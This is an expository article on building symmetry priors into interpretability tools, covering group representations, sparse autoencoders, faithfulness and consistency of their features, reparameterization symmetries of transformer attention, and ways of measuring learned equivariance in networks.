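# Building known symmetries into interpretability tools and what that does for reliability

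## Symmetries, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a tool to be reliable

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. A network passes its input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. The field's most common tools break these activations into simpler parts, in the hope that each part represents one recognisable concept. Most of these tools treat the parts as independent, so a part that responds to horizontal edges is treated as no more closely related to one that responds to vertical edges than to one that responds to dogs.

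Researchers often know something about the data or the network before they begin, and a smaller line of work builds this knowledge into the tools. For example, they may know that a galaxy is the same galaxy when the photograph is upside down, that two networks with different weights can compute the same function, or that hues run in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. An assumption built into a tool before it sees any data is called a prior. Many of these priors concern symmetry and are described using group theory, the mathematics of transformations.

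### Four edge detectors

Four detectors in an image-recognition network might all take the same patch of a picture as input. Each responds to an edge between light and dark, and they differ only in whether the light side is at the top, left, bottom or right. Suppose their activations on some picture are (5, 1, 0, 2), in that order. If the picture is given a quarter turn anticlockwise, the light at the top moves to the left, so the second detector now gives the 5. The new activations are (2, 5, 1, 0), which are the same four numbers shifted one place to the right, with the last moved to the front.

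The rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, which is a set of transformations you can combine and undo without leaving the set. For example, two quarter turns make a half turn, and a 270-degree turn undoes a quarter turn. Mathematicians call this group C4. The orbit of a picture is the set of all versions of it that the group can produce. Most pictures have four, but a plain plus sign has only one because it looks the same after every quarter turn.

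An equivariant quantity changes in a predictable way when the input is transformed. The list of four activations is equivariant, since a quarter turn shifts it by one place whatever the picture shows. An invariant quantity does not change. The sum of the four activations is invariant, since it is 8 both before and after the turn. In symbols, an invariant function satisfies f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every group element g, and an equivariant one satisfies f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x), where the matrix ρ(g) depends on the transformation but not on the picture. An invariant quantity loses information, so nobody can tell from the sum alone which way the edge faces.

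The matrices ρ(g) make up a group representation: one matrix for each group element, such that multiplying the matrices mirrors combining the transformations. For the quarter turn the matrix is

```
0 0 0 1
1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 1 0
```

The square of the quarter-turn matrix represents the half turn, and its fourth power is the identity matrix, because four quarter turns bring the picture back to where it began. In *Equivariant neural networks and piecewise linear representation theory*, Gibson, Tubbenhauer and Williamson (2024) warn that machine-learning researchers also use "representation" to mean something different, a network's activations.

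A suitable change of coordinates splits this group representation into smaller blocks that never mix under rotation. Write the four activations as a, b, c and d:

| Quantity | Before | After a quarter turn | What the turn does |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b + c + d | 8 | 8 | nothing |
| a − b + c − d | 2 | −2 | flips the sign |
| (a − c, b − d) | (5, −1) | (1, 5) | rotates the pair by 90 degrees |

Each row is an irreducible representation, meaning that it contains no smaller independent blocks. The pair in the last row can't be split further because rotating a plane by 90 degrees leaves no line through the centre in place. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) derives the same kind of list for a cyclic group of any size: an unchanging part, a sign-flipping part if the size is even, and otherwise planes that rotate at different speeds. This decomposition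 is equivalent to the Fourier transform, with each block corresponding to a frequency.

Making a network respect a symmetry greatly reduces its number of free weights. A general 4-by-4 weight matrix has 16 free entries, but one that is equivariant under the quarter turn has only 4, since its first row determines the rest. For shifts of a 10-by-10 image that wraps round at the borders, Gibson and colleagues count 100 free entries instead of 10,000. Equivariant linear maps also keep different irreducible blocks separate, but nonlinear steps can mix them. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the purely rotating list (3, 1, −3, −1) into (3, 1, 0, 0), which has a nonzero sum and a nonzero alternating sum. The reverse doesn't happen, since the alternating list (2, −2, 2, −2) becomes (2, 0, 2, 0), which has a nonzero sum but no rotating part. Gibson and colleagues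 prove a general rule for which blocks can produce components in which others.

Real networks develop such families without anyone designing them in. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes many of them in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its curve detectors come in ten rotated copies, and rotating a picture that activates one copy makes the others respond as expected. Later layers combine the curve detectors into circle detectors, which respond at any rotation, much like the sum above. The families fit group theory only approximately, because some have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing and others involve sets of transformations with a weaker structure than a group.

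### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Edge detectors in a vision network often correspond to single neurons, meaning single entries in the list of activations. This is rare in language models, so researchers look instead for directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, one for each concept: h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the direction for concept i, αᵢ is its strength on input x, and most of the strengths are zero. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers only some. They find good support for the weak version, partly because adding a single direction to a model's activations can steer its behaviour. They also list a growing set of counterexamples to the strong version,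 and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

A network uses superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap, and one active feature then looks like faint activity in others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that superposition depends on how often features are active. They trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon. Rare features are seldom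 active together, and a ReLU can filter out small interference. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a high-dimensional network could store far more features than it has dimensions. It is still a hypothesis that large language models rely on superposition to the same degree, though most of the tools assume it.

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, a program can try to recover the directions from many examples. The standard program is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. The list is its dictionary, each direction in it is a feature, and the strength of a feature on a given input is a latent. An encoder computes the latents from the activations x, and a decoder adds the features back up:

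f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the features. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The squared difference between x and x̂ measures reconstruction error. The sum of the latents, which ReLU keeps from going negative, is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its strength. Designers usually fix the length of each feature at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the features to compensate. The penalty also shrinks latents that ought to be large. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

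In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each word or word fragment, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active in a test on ten million word fragments.

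A dictionary lists parts but doesn't show how the network uses them, so researchers also look for circuits. A circuit is a connected part of the network that is said to carry out a particular computation. Its nodes can be whole components or SAE features, and its edges are the paths information takes between them. A standard example is the induction circuit in small language models, which continues repeated sequences. After A B C A B, it predicts C. One component copies information about each word to the next position, so the position of C carries a trace of the first B. A second component, acting at the latest B, uses that trace to locate C and raises its probability as the next word.

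### One concept, four directions

An ordinary SAE cannot represent the relation between the four edge detectors. Suppose that a network distinguishes 1,000 concepts in microscope images, where objects lie at any angle, and that its activations change with the angle. With four orientations, a dictionary that captures these activations may need 4,000 directions, one for each concept in each orientation. The loss does not link the four directions that belong to one concept. Each has its own encoder and decoder weights and, if the orientations are equally common, is trained on about a quarter of the concept's examples. A researcher who labels the dictionary gets 4,000 separate entries, with nothing to show which ones are the same concept rotated by 90 degrees.

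The figure of 4,000 is an upper limit, because a concept that the network already treats invariantly needs only one direction, and one that looks the same after a half turn needs two. The limit grows with the size of the symmetry group, so 16 orientations would raise it to 16,000. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that neither a small dictionary nor one with four times as many latents works well, because the small one learns directions that match none of the true features and the larger one learns directions that overlap heavily. They instead propose storing each concept once, together with a matrix that rotates it.

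### Faithful and consistent

A reliable tool ought to tell the truth about the model, and it ought to give the same answer twice. These are separate properties.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Researchers usually test it with an intervention, replacing the activations of the features that an explanation names as the cause of some behaviour and checking whether the behaviour changes by the predicted amount. Accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, then trained four leading kinds of SAE on them. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The true features of real models are unknown, and Templeton and colleagues conceded that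 they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether their features captured the model's computations.

Feature consistency is the degree to which separate training runs of a tool find the same features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as equivalent if they differ only in the order and scaling of their features. To score a pair of dictionaries, they match each feature aᵢ in one with a single partner bⱼ in the other and choose the matching that makes the average similarity as high as possible:

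score = (1/n) · max Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

Here n is the number of features, and each term is the absolute cosine of the angle between two paired features, so identical dictionaries score 1. SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights often score well below 1.

A tool can be perfectly consistent without being faithful at all. For example, a program that ignores the network and always prints the same list of random directions would score 1 for consistency. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations with either the feature directions or the activation patterns held at random values. These partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features looked, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting properties of the input from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. Scores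 like these therefore don't show that a dictionary reflects what the model learned.

The reverse also happens. Suppose a network uses a whole plane as one unit, like the rotating pair in the table, and activity spreads evenly around it. One training run may describe the plane with axes at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with axes at 45 and 135. Although both runs cover the same plane, each axis and its closest match in the other run have a cosine similarity of only 0.71. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that different training runs of an SAE can recover the same region of activation space without agreeing on the individual features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

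Under ideal conditions, perfect reconstruction guarantees both faithfulness and consistency. Song and colleagues show this by adapting a theorem from the older field of dictionary learning. It assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most k features, that no two different combinations of k features give the same activation, and that the data cover enough combinations. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct such data perfectly are then the same up to order and scaling, so they match the true dictionary as well as each other. These conditions are hard to meet. Covering enough combinations takes a lot of data, and the theorem uses a set of 940,800 examples for just 16 features with three active at a time. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct perfectly, so in practice researchers have to measure faithfulness and consistency separately.

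### Three sources of prior knowledge

Input symmetries are the most familiar kind of prior. They assume that when the data is transformed, for example by rotating an image, the network's activations respond in a regular way. This assumption can fail for a particular network even when the symmetry seems obvious in the data. It can also be wrong for the task. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9, and a network that reads digits needs to distinguish the two.

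A reparameterization changes a network's weights but keeps its outputs the same on every input. Elhage and colleagues give a simple example. Many language models begin by turning each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the next layer's weights by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The new model computes exactly what the old one did, but each coordinate of its embeddings means something different, so a finding about "coordinate 12" depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A ReLU removes most of this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately. Reordering the coordinates or rescaling them by positive numbers still leaves the outputs unchanged, but a general rotation doesn't. This kind of prior follows from algebra, so it needs no experimental support, and it restricts which findings are worth reporting.

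Assuming a shape for a concept means assuming where its activations lie. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that interpretable features sometimes have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. If a network placed hues around a circle, for instance, no single direction would capture them, and an ordinary SAE would have to cover the circle with a dozen or so separate features, one for reds, one for oranges and so on. A tool that assumes circles could report one circle and a position on it. Such a curved, low-dimensional shape is called a concept manifold. A researcher can assume one by guessing its geometry, without specifying a transformation of the input, but the guess may suit one concept and not another.

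### The question

For all three symmetries, the central question is whether building them into interpretability tools makes the tools more faithful and consistent or hides structure that the model uses.

One argument for using priors is that many dictionaries fit the same activations about equally well, and a correct assumption rules out many of them, including those that scatter one concept over unrelated entries. With fewer candidates left, separate training runs can differ less, and the features they share are more likely to be real. In support of this, Erdogan and Lucic report that SAEs with the right symmetry built in produced features that were more useful for classifying images, although these SAEs often reconstructed the activations less accurately.

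The opposing view is that a prior imposes its own form on whatever the model does. If a network has three rotated copies of a detector but lacks the fourth, a tool that generates the fourth by rotation will show a complete family that the network does not have. Agreement between runs then proves little, since the tool may not allow them to differ. Song and colleagues raise a related concern about one existing method, whose geometric constraints may make the dictionary more stable but limit what it can express. The symmetric SAEs' poorer reconstructions are consistent with both views, because the part of the activations they leave out could be clutter or something the network relies on.

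## Deciding which changes of coordinates a finding must survive

Every finding should at least survive reparameterization, since we need no experiments to know that reparameterizing a network leaves its function unchanged. If two sets of weights compute the same function, a finding that holds for only one of them describes the weights rather than the function.

You can reorder the hidden units of a ReLU layer, or rescale them by positive factors, without changing the network's output, as long as you adjust the weights to match. To reorder two hidden units in a network that computes W₂ ReLU(W₁x), you swap two rows of W₁ and the matching two columns of W₂, so each unit keeps its connections. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey what other kinds of layer allow. With tanh, another common nonlinearity, you can flip the signs of both a unit's incoming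 and outgoing weights. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, tanh networks have no symmetries besides reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks can have further, hidden symmetries, so a list of the known ones may be incomplete.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have much more freedom than this. They move information between positions in a text through attention heads. A head multiplies the activations at each position by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query q, and by another, W_K, to get a key k. The score qᵀk determines how much one position draws on another. Since the head uses queries and keys only to compute these scores, you can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the inverse transpose of A, and the two changes cancel:

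(Aq)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀk) = qᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀk = qᵀk

A second pair of matrices, W_V and W_O, carries the information from one position to the other, and only their product matters. Zhao and colleagues list three symmetry groups for a layer with h heads:

| Part of the layer | Change that leaves the outputs the same | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key weights of a head | multiply one by an invertible matrix, the other by its inverse transpose | GL(d_k), for queries with d_k coordinates |
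| Value and output weights of a head | multiply one by an invertible matrix, the other by its inverse | GL(d_v), for values with d_v coordinates |
| Whole heads | put them in a different order | S_h, the permutations of h objects |

GL(n) is the group of all invertible n-by-n matrices. Each attention head has two such symmetry groups of its own, one of which acts on its query and key weights. If the head's queries are 64-dimensional, those weights have 64² = 4,096 degrees of freedom that do not affect the output.

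Suppose two positions have the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1). These are perpendicular, so a researcher might conclude that they select unrelated information. Doubling the first coordinate of every query and halving the first coordinate of every key leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, a key of (3, 1) becomes (1.5, 1), and its scores with the two queries are still 4 and 2. But the queries are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine between them is (4 − 1)/(√5 · √5) = 0.6. Using a factor of c instead of 2 gives a cosine of (c² − 1)/(c² + 1), which can take any value between −1 and 1. A claim based on this cosine therefore depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model has.

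The same rescaling can change which heads engineers choose to remove. Engineers often rank heads by their gradients, meaning how fast the training loss changes as a head's weights change, then remove the lowest-ranked ones. Multiplying a head's query weights by c divides their gradient by c. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) proved that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads without changing a single prediction. In 66 tests on text classifiers, a median of one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling. In the most extreme case, removing the 22 lowest-ranked heads from a sentiment classifier left it with 50.92% accuracy when the ranking used the original weights and 94.84% when it used the rescaled ones, though the two lists differed in just four heads. Rescaling every head to a standard balance before ranking made the two lists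 identical in every test, but Kim points out that the resulting list can still be a bad one.

Most SAEs read from the residual stream, the running list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to. Fewer changes of coordinates leave the model's outputs unchanged here. You can rotate the whole stream if you also rotate everything the layers write and undo the rotation in everything they read, but the normalisation steps between layers limit which rotations work. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) gives the group of allowed transformations for each of the two common kinds of normalisation. RMSNorm, which divides the activations by their overall size, allows every rotation and reflection. LayerNorm, which also subtracts their mean, allows only those that leave the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

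Karasan then measured how much ignoring this freedom can change results. Parallel analysis, a standard statistical method, estimates the number of components in a set of activations by comparing it with copies in which each coordinate has been shuffled separately, so the estimate depends on the choice of coordinates. Across five language models, rotating the stream changed the estimate for 79% of texts in the median comparison, usually by a few components out of nearly 40. When Karasan used the method to judge whether a text contained the evidence for an answer, rotation changed 26% of the verdicts. Rerunning the method with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 verdicts. Scores built from inner products between activations stayed the same under rotation to seven decimal places, and they separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well as parallel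 analysis did.

### What a claim has to specify

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general test. In their framework, a claim about activations has four parts:

- a group G of transformations that count as mere changes of description
- the kind of object the claim is about, such as a vector, a line or a plane
- a procedure F that computes the object from the activations φ
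- a predicate P, the property that the claim ascribes to the object

The procedure F must be equivariant and the predicate P invariant, meaning that F(gφ) = gF(φ) and P(gm) = P(m) for every g in G and every object m. One example is the claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions. Here each object is a pair of lines, the procedure might find each line by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and the predicate is that the lines meet at 90 degrees. Subtracting averages works in any coordinates, but only some changes of coordinates preserve a right angle, so the predicate limits which changes the claim survives.

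Yao and colleagues mostly consider three groups, each contained in the one before. Affine transformations send activations x to Ax + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t a fixed shift. Similarities allow only rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts. Isometries drop the scaling. The table gives the largest group under which some common quantities survive:

| Largest group | Quantities that survive it |
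|---|---|
| Affine transformations | rank, the span of a set of directions, the dimension in which two subspaces overlap |
| Similarities | angles and cosines between directions, leading principal components, effective rank, nearest neighbours |
| Isometries | lengths, distances, the strength of an intervention, an SAE's reconstruction error |

The cosines in this table compare directions. Cosines between raw activations also change with the shift t, so a large average activation can distort them unless researchers subtract the average first.

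Anyone could make a claim pass by choosing a tiny group, so Yao and colleagues measure a claim's strength by the largest group under which it holds. They also require the group to contain every transformation that the architecture already permits where the researcher reads the activations. In the residual stream, such changes to a head's query and key weights have no effect on the activations, so they rule out no claims there. At the queries themselves, they rule out all claims about angles and lengths. Multiplying every query by c multiplies the inner product of any two queries by c², so only an inner product of zero could stay the same under all invertible matrices.

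Many recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the position in the text. This shrinks the group, because the permitted changes can now only rotate and scale each pair as a unit. The example above is ruled out because it stretches only one coordinate of a pair, but a version with two pairs still works. The queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular, and doubling the first pair of coordinates in each gives a cosine of 0.6, as before.

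Yao and colleagues found this problem in KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys whose cosine similarity to other keys is high. Two models with the same function could discard different words. Their replacement measures how much an attention score changes, on average, when one key takes another's place:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂), where Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries

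If the two queries in the first example are equally common, Ω is the identity matrix and d is the ordinary distance. After the rescaling, the first diagonal entry of Ω is 4 and the first coordinate of every key is half as large, so d is unchanged.

### Probes, steering vectors and refusal

The framework also separates two kinds of vector that researchers often treat as interchangeable. A linear probe uses weights w to read a property from the activations x as wᵀx. Researchers add a steering vector v to the activations to change the model's behaviour. If the activations change from x to Ax, the steering vector must become Av to have the same effect, while the probe must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same reading, the same pair of transformations that applies to queries and keys.

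Suppose a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Doubling the first coordinate of the activations turns the steering vector into (2, 1) and the probe into (0.5, 1), and the cosine drops to 0.8. A rotation would have kept it at 1, because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself. Comparing the two by cosine therefore makes sense if the allowed coordinate changes are similarities, which include rotations and uniform scaling. Adding the probe's weights to the activations makes sense only if the allowed changes are isometries, because uniform scaling lengthens one vector and shortens the other.

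Yao and colleagues use a well-known study of refusal to show how the object can change within a single analysis. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the model refuse, and in a separate experiment, removing the component along it stopped the model refusing. They presented both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. But the vector's length mattered in the first experiment, while in the second they scaled it to length 1 before removing the component, so only its direction mattered. Yao and colleagues accept both experiments but object to the combined conclusion, which is stronger than either result supports because the two results concern different objects with different symmetry groups.

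### The symmetry already inside a sparse autoencoder

An ordinary SAE's squared-error loss has a choice of group built into it. If every activation x becomes Ax + t, multiplying the SAE's features by A and its encoder weights by A⁻¹, then adjusting the biases, leaves every latent's value unchanged. But the reconstruction error changes from x − x̂ to A(x − x̂), and its squared length stays the same for every possible error only if A is a rotation or reflection. The loss therefore depends on lengths and angles, even though the idea that activations are sums of features does not. Stretching one coordinate tenfold multiplies the squared error along it by 100, so training may devote more features to it.

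Multiplying the feature matrix by an invertible matrix B and the latents by B⁻¹ leaves the reconstructions unchanged. The sparsity penalty rules out most of these changes of coordinates, leaving only reordering and sign changes, and a ReLU rules out sign changes too because it keeps latents from going negative. The consistency score of Song and colleagues therefore ignores order and sign.

An SAE's squared-error loss depends on lengths and angles, so it matters which activations the SAE is trained on. In the residual stream, Karasan's groups contain only rotations and reflections, which leave the squared error unchanged. But two models that compute the same function could have differently stretched queries in a head, and SAEs trained on those queries might then learn dictionaries that differ in ways no relabelling or rotation could undo.

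### Equivalent models and invariant quantities

Yao and colleagues start from the architecture and work out which activations count as equivalent. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from two models with identical outputs and ask how different their activations can be. They answer this for the final layer, where a model multiplies its last activations h(x) by a readout matrix U to score each possible next word. Suppose that U₁h₁(x) = U₂h₂(x) for every input, both models have d final activations, both readouts have rank d, and the first model's activations span all d dimensions. Then exactly one invertible matrix A satisfies h₂(x) = Ah₁(x) for all inputs. This holds because a readout of rank d loses no information, so a linear map can recover the second model's activations from the scores. If the readouts include biases, the relation can also include a shift, which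 makes it affine.

This restricts the probes that researchers can use for claims about more than one model. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has finitely many adjustable coefficients that enter linearly, and is closed under affine changes of coordinates, it must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the family of degree one. Affine changes don't preserve sparsity in the coordinates. In a test with artificial data, a full quadratic probe kept its predictions after a change of coordinates, while one limited to 50 chosen terms did far worse than always guessing the average.

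Real models agree only approximately, so the linear relation between them holds better for some concepts than for others. Lee and Kondor trained probes on the language model Qwen-7B and moved them to Mistral-7B with a linear map fitted without labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe for toxic text fell from 0.976 to 0.926, while the probe for attempts to bypass a model's safeguards fell from 0.974 to 0.669. They also warn that the affine rule may not hold at all in middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs.

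Another response is to avoid coordinates by working only with quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, as François and Ravera (2026) propose in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*. They replace the query and key weights with the product W_QᵀW_K, the value and output weights with W_OW_V, and the activations X, which have one row per word, with the table of inner products XXᵀ. They describe the query-key symmetry as a group of rotations and reflections because they apply the same matrix to the query and key weights. The survey's larger group applies a matrix to one and its inverse transpose to the other, which also leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged.

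François and Ravera's proposal is conceptual, and they ran no experiments. They caution that LayerNorm, biases and nonlinear layers break the full symmetry in real transformers. Karasan's scores, which use only inner products, are the closest thing to a test of the proposal, and they lost little. But XXᵀ only describes how the words in one text relate to each other. It contains no directions to label or steer with, which are what an SAE is meant to provide. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) instead randomizes the coordinates on every forward pass, which turns the freedom to choose coordinates into a constraint on the model.

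### Training may favour particular coordinates

A finding that depends on a network's coordinates may still be informative if training tends to produce those coordinates, since a researcher studies one trained network, not every network that computes the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but say that such a finding describes the weights together with the training procedure. Before generalising, a researcher would have to show that the finding recurs across training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

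There is good reason to expect training to favor some coordinates over others. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by about the same amount, so a gradient of (3, 1) produces a step along (1, 1). If one axis had pointed along the gradient, the step would have followed it exactly. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that started out identical except for a rotation inside each attention head. The two stayed equivalent under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step. By the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%, so the choice of coordinates had changed the function the network learned.

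Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also treats equivalent weights differently. If a query weight and a key weight must multiply to 4, the values 2 and 2 have a sum of squares of 8, while 4 and 1 have 17. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) shows that penalising two factors this way also penalises their product and favours products of low rank. When the penalty is at its lowest for a given product of full rank, the only changes still possible within a head are rotations and reflections, which preserve cosines. The cosine of 0.6 in the earlier example could then be meaningful, because the function and the penalty together would determine it. Kim's measurements partly support this. In eight public models, balancing the overall size of the query and key weights took factors of only 0.837 to 1.077. However, these measurements don't cover individual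 coordinates within a head, and even mild rescalings of value and output weights changed which heads Kim's rankings removed.

For the residual stream, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two idealised networks can be exactly equivalent even though no coordinate of one matches any coordinate of the other. In actual networks, coordinates match slightly better than chance. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared 12 language models on 627 sentences. They paired each coordinate of one model with the most strongly correlated coordinate of another. On held-out sentences, the correlation averaged 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original coordinates did better in all 12 pairs of models tested, including two copies of one model trained from different random seeds. The original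 coordinates also matched human brain recordings and linguistic features better than randomly rotated ones did, but the best rotation beat them in nearly every comparison.

De Varda and colleagues call the coordinates "partially canonical". Their result is enough to show that single coordinates in the residual stream are not meaningless, and it gives some support to studies of individual neurons. But random axes do nearly as well, so a claim about a particular coordinate still needs its own evidence from separately trained models.

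## Testing whether the model respects the symmetry

Unlike a reparameterization symmetry, a symmetry of the data may not carry over to a network trained on it. A network that classifies blood cells, for example, may respond irregularly to rotated photographs. The first step is therefore to measure how the activations change when the input changes.

The measurement compares φ(x), a layer's activations on an input x, with φ(gx), its activations on the transformed input. The layer is equivariant if a single map M turns φ(x) into φ(gx) for every x. This is a weak requirement if M can be any map, because every layer that loses no information meets it. You could reconstruct the input from its activations, transform it and compute the layer's activations again. The map therefore also needs to be simple, and most tools need it to be linear.

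### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, fitted such maps for AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet is a convolutional network (CNN), so it applies the same small filters at every position in an image. For each of its five convolutional layers, they looked for a matrix A and a vector b such that φ(gx) ≈ Aφ(x) + b. They then transformed test images, used a fitted map to compensate for the transformation at one layer, and ran the remaining layers to classify the result. On untransformed images, the network's error rate was 43%.

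| Change to the image | Error with no correction | Error with correction at layer 1 | Error with correction at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flip | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Vertical flip | 75% | 43% | 51% |
| Quarter turn | 75% | 44% | 53% |
| Shrinking | 61% | 45% | 50% |

A linear map at the first layer undoes almost all the damage from a vertical flip or a quarter turn, but a map at the fifth layer leaves some of it. A map adds nothing for horizontal flips because the network is already close to invariant to them. Lenc and Vedaldi say the same of shrinking, though the 61% error without a map doesn't fit that description well.

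They also counted how many channels (the outputs of single filters) they could treat as unchanged by a transformation without much harm to the classifications. From the first layer to the fifth, the share rose from 54% to over 99% for horizontal flips but fell from 44% to 22% for quarter turns. A network can therefore be nearly invariant to one transformation and far from invariant to another.

A test that fits a matrix between two sets of activations can overfit, because the matrix has a huge number of entries. In an experiment with hand-designed image features, Lenc and Vedaldi had 1,000 training images to fit a matrix with about a million entries. Rotating an image by a half turn only reorders these features, but ordinary least squares failed to find the reordering. A method that let each output depend on just five inputs found it exactly.

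Matching the activations closely also didn't guarantee that the rest of the network could use the reconstructions. From the third layer on, maps fitted to reproduce the activations had lower reconstruction error than maps fitted to preserve the classifications, but gave much worse classifications.

### Curve detectors and their circuits

A fitted matrix can show that activations change predictably without showing which features are responsible. The rotated curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 fill in some of this detail, because the symmetry also appears in the weights that connect them. In symbols, the weight from detector a to detector b satisfies

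W(a → b) = W(Ta → Tb)

where T rotates both detectors by the same angle, so the weight depends only on their relative orientation. Among four curve detectors at 90-degree intervals, each one excites the detector with the same orientation in the next layer and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. The spatial pattern of the weights rotates with them. This is approximately the structure of the equivariant 4-by-4 matrix, whose first row determines the rest, but here it came from training.

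The families differ in size and type. Curve detectors repeat only after a full turn, line detectors after a half turn, and some detectors of hatched textures after a quarter turn. Rotated families are common in the early layers but less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right. A symmetry group that suits one layer may therefore not suit another.

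Some of the gaps in these families disappear when researchers look at directions instead of single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained ordinary SAEs on the network's early layers and tested the resulting features with artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered. The SAEs had no rotational symmetry built in, so they could not have created the missing curve detectors by rotating the others.

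Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the mixed feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger, which suggests that the mixture was partly a failure of the SAE. Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents selected examples, not a systematic survey. Even so, the examples show that a gap among a network's neurons is poor evidence that its representations have the same gap.

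### The Lie derivative

Inspecting families by hand is slow, and a single score makes it possible to compare many networks. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, proposed one for continuous transformations such as rotation by any angle. Let g_t be a rotation by angle t, and let ρ(g_t) be the matching change in the output of a network f. The Lie derivative is

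Lf(x) = d/dt [ρ(g_t)⁻¹ f(g_t x)] at t = 0

To compute the Lie derivative Lf(x), you rotate the image x by a tiny angle, run the network f, undo the rotation in the output and measure how quickly the result drifts from the original output. An equivariant network has no drift, so its Lie derivative is zero. Rotation should not change a classifier's scores, so for a classifier you skip the undo step. The local equivariance error, or LEE, is the average of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the data, divided by the number of outputs.

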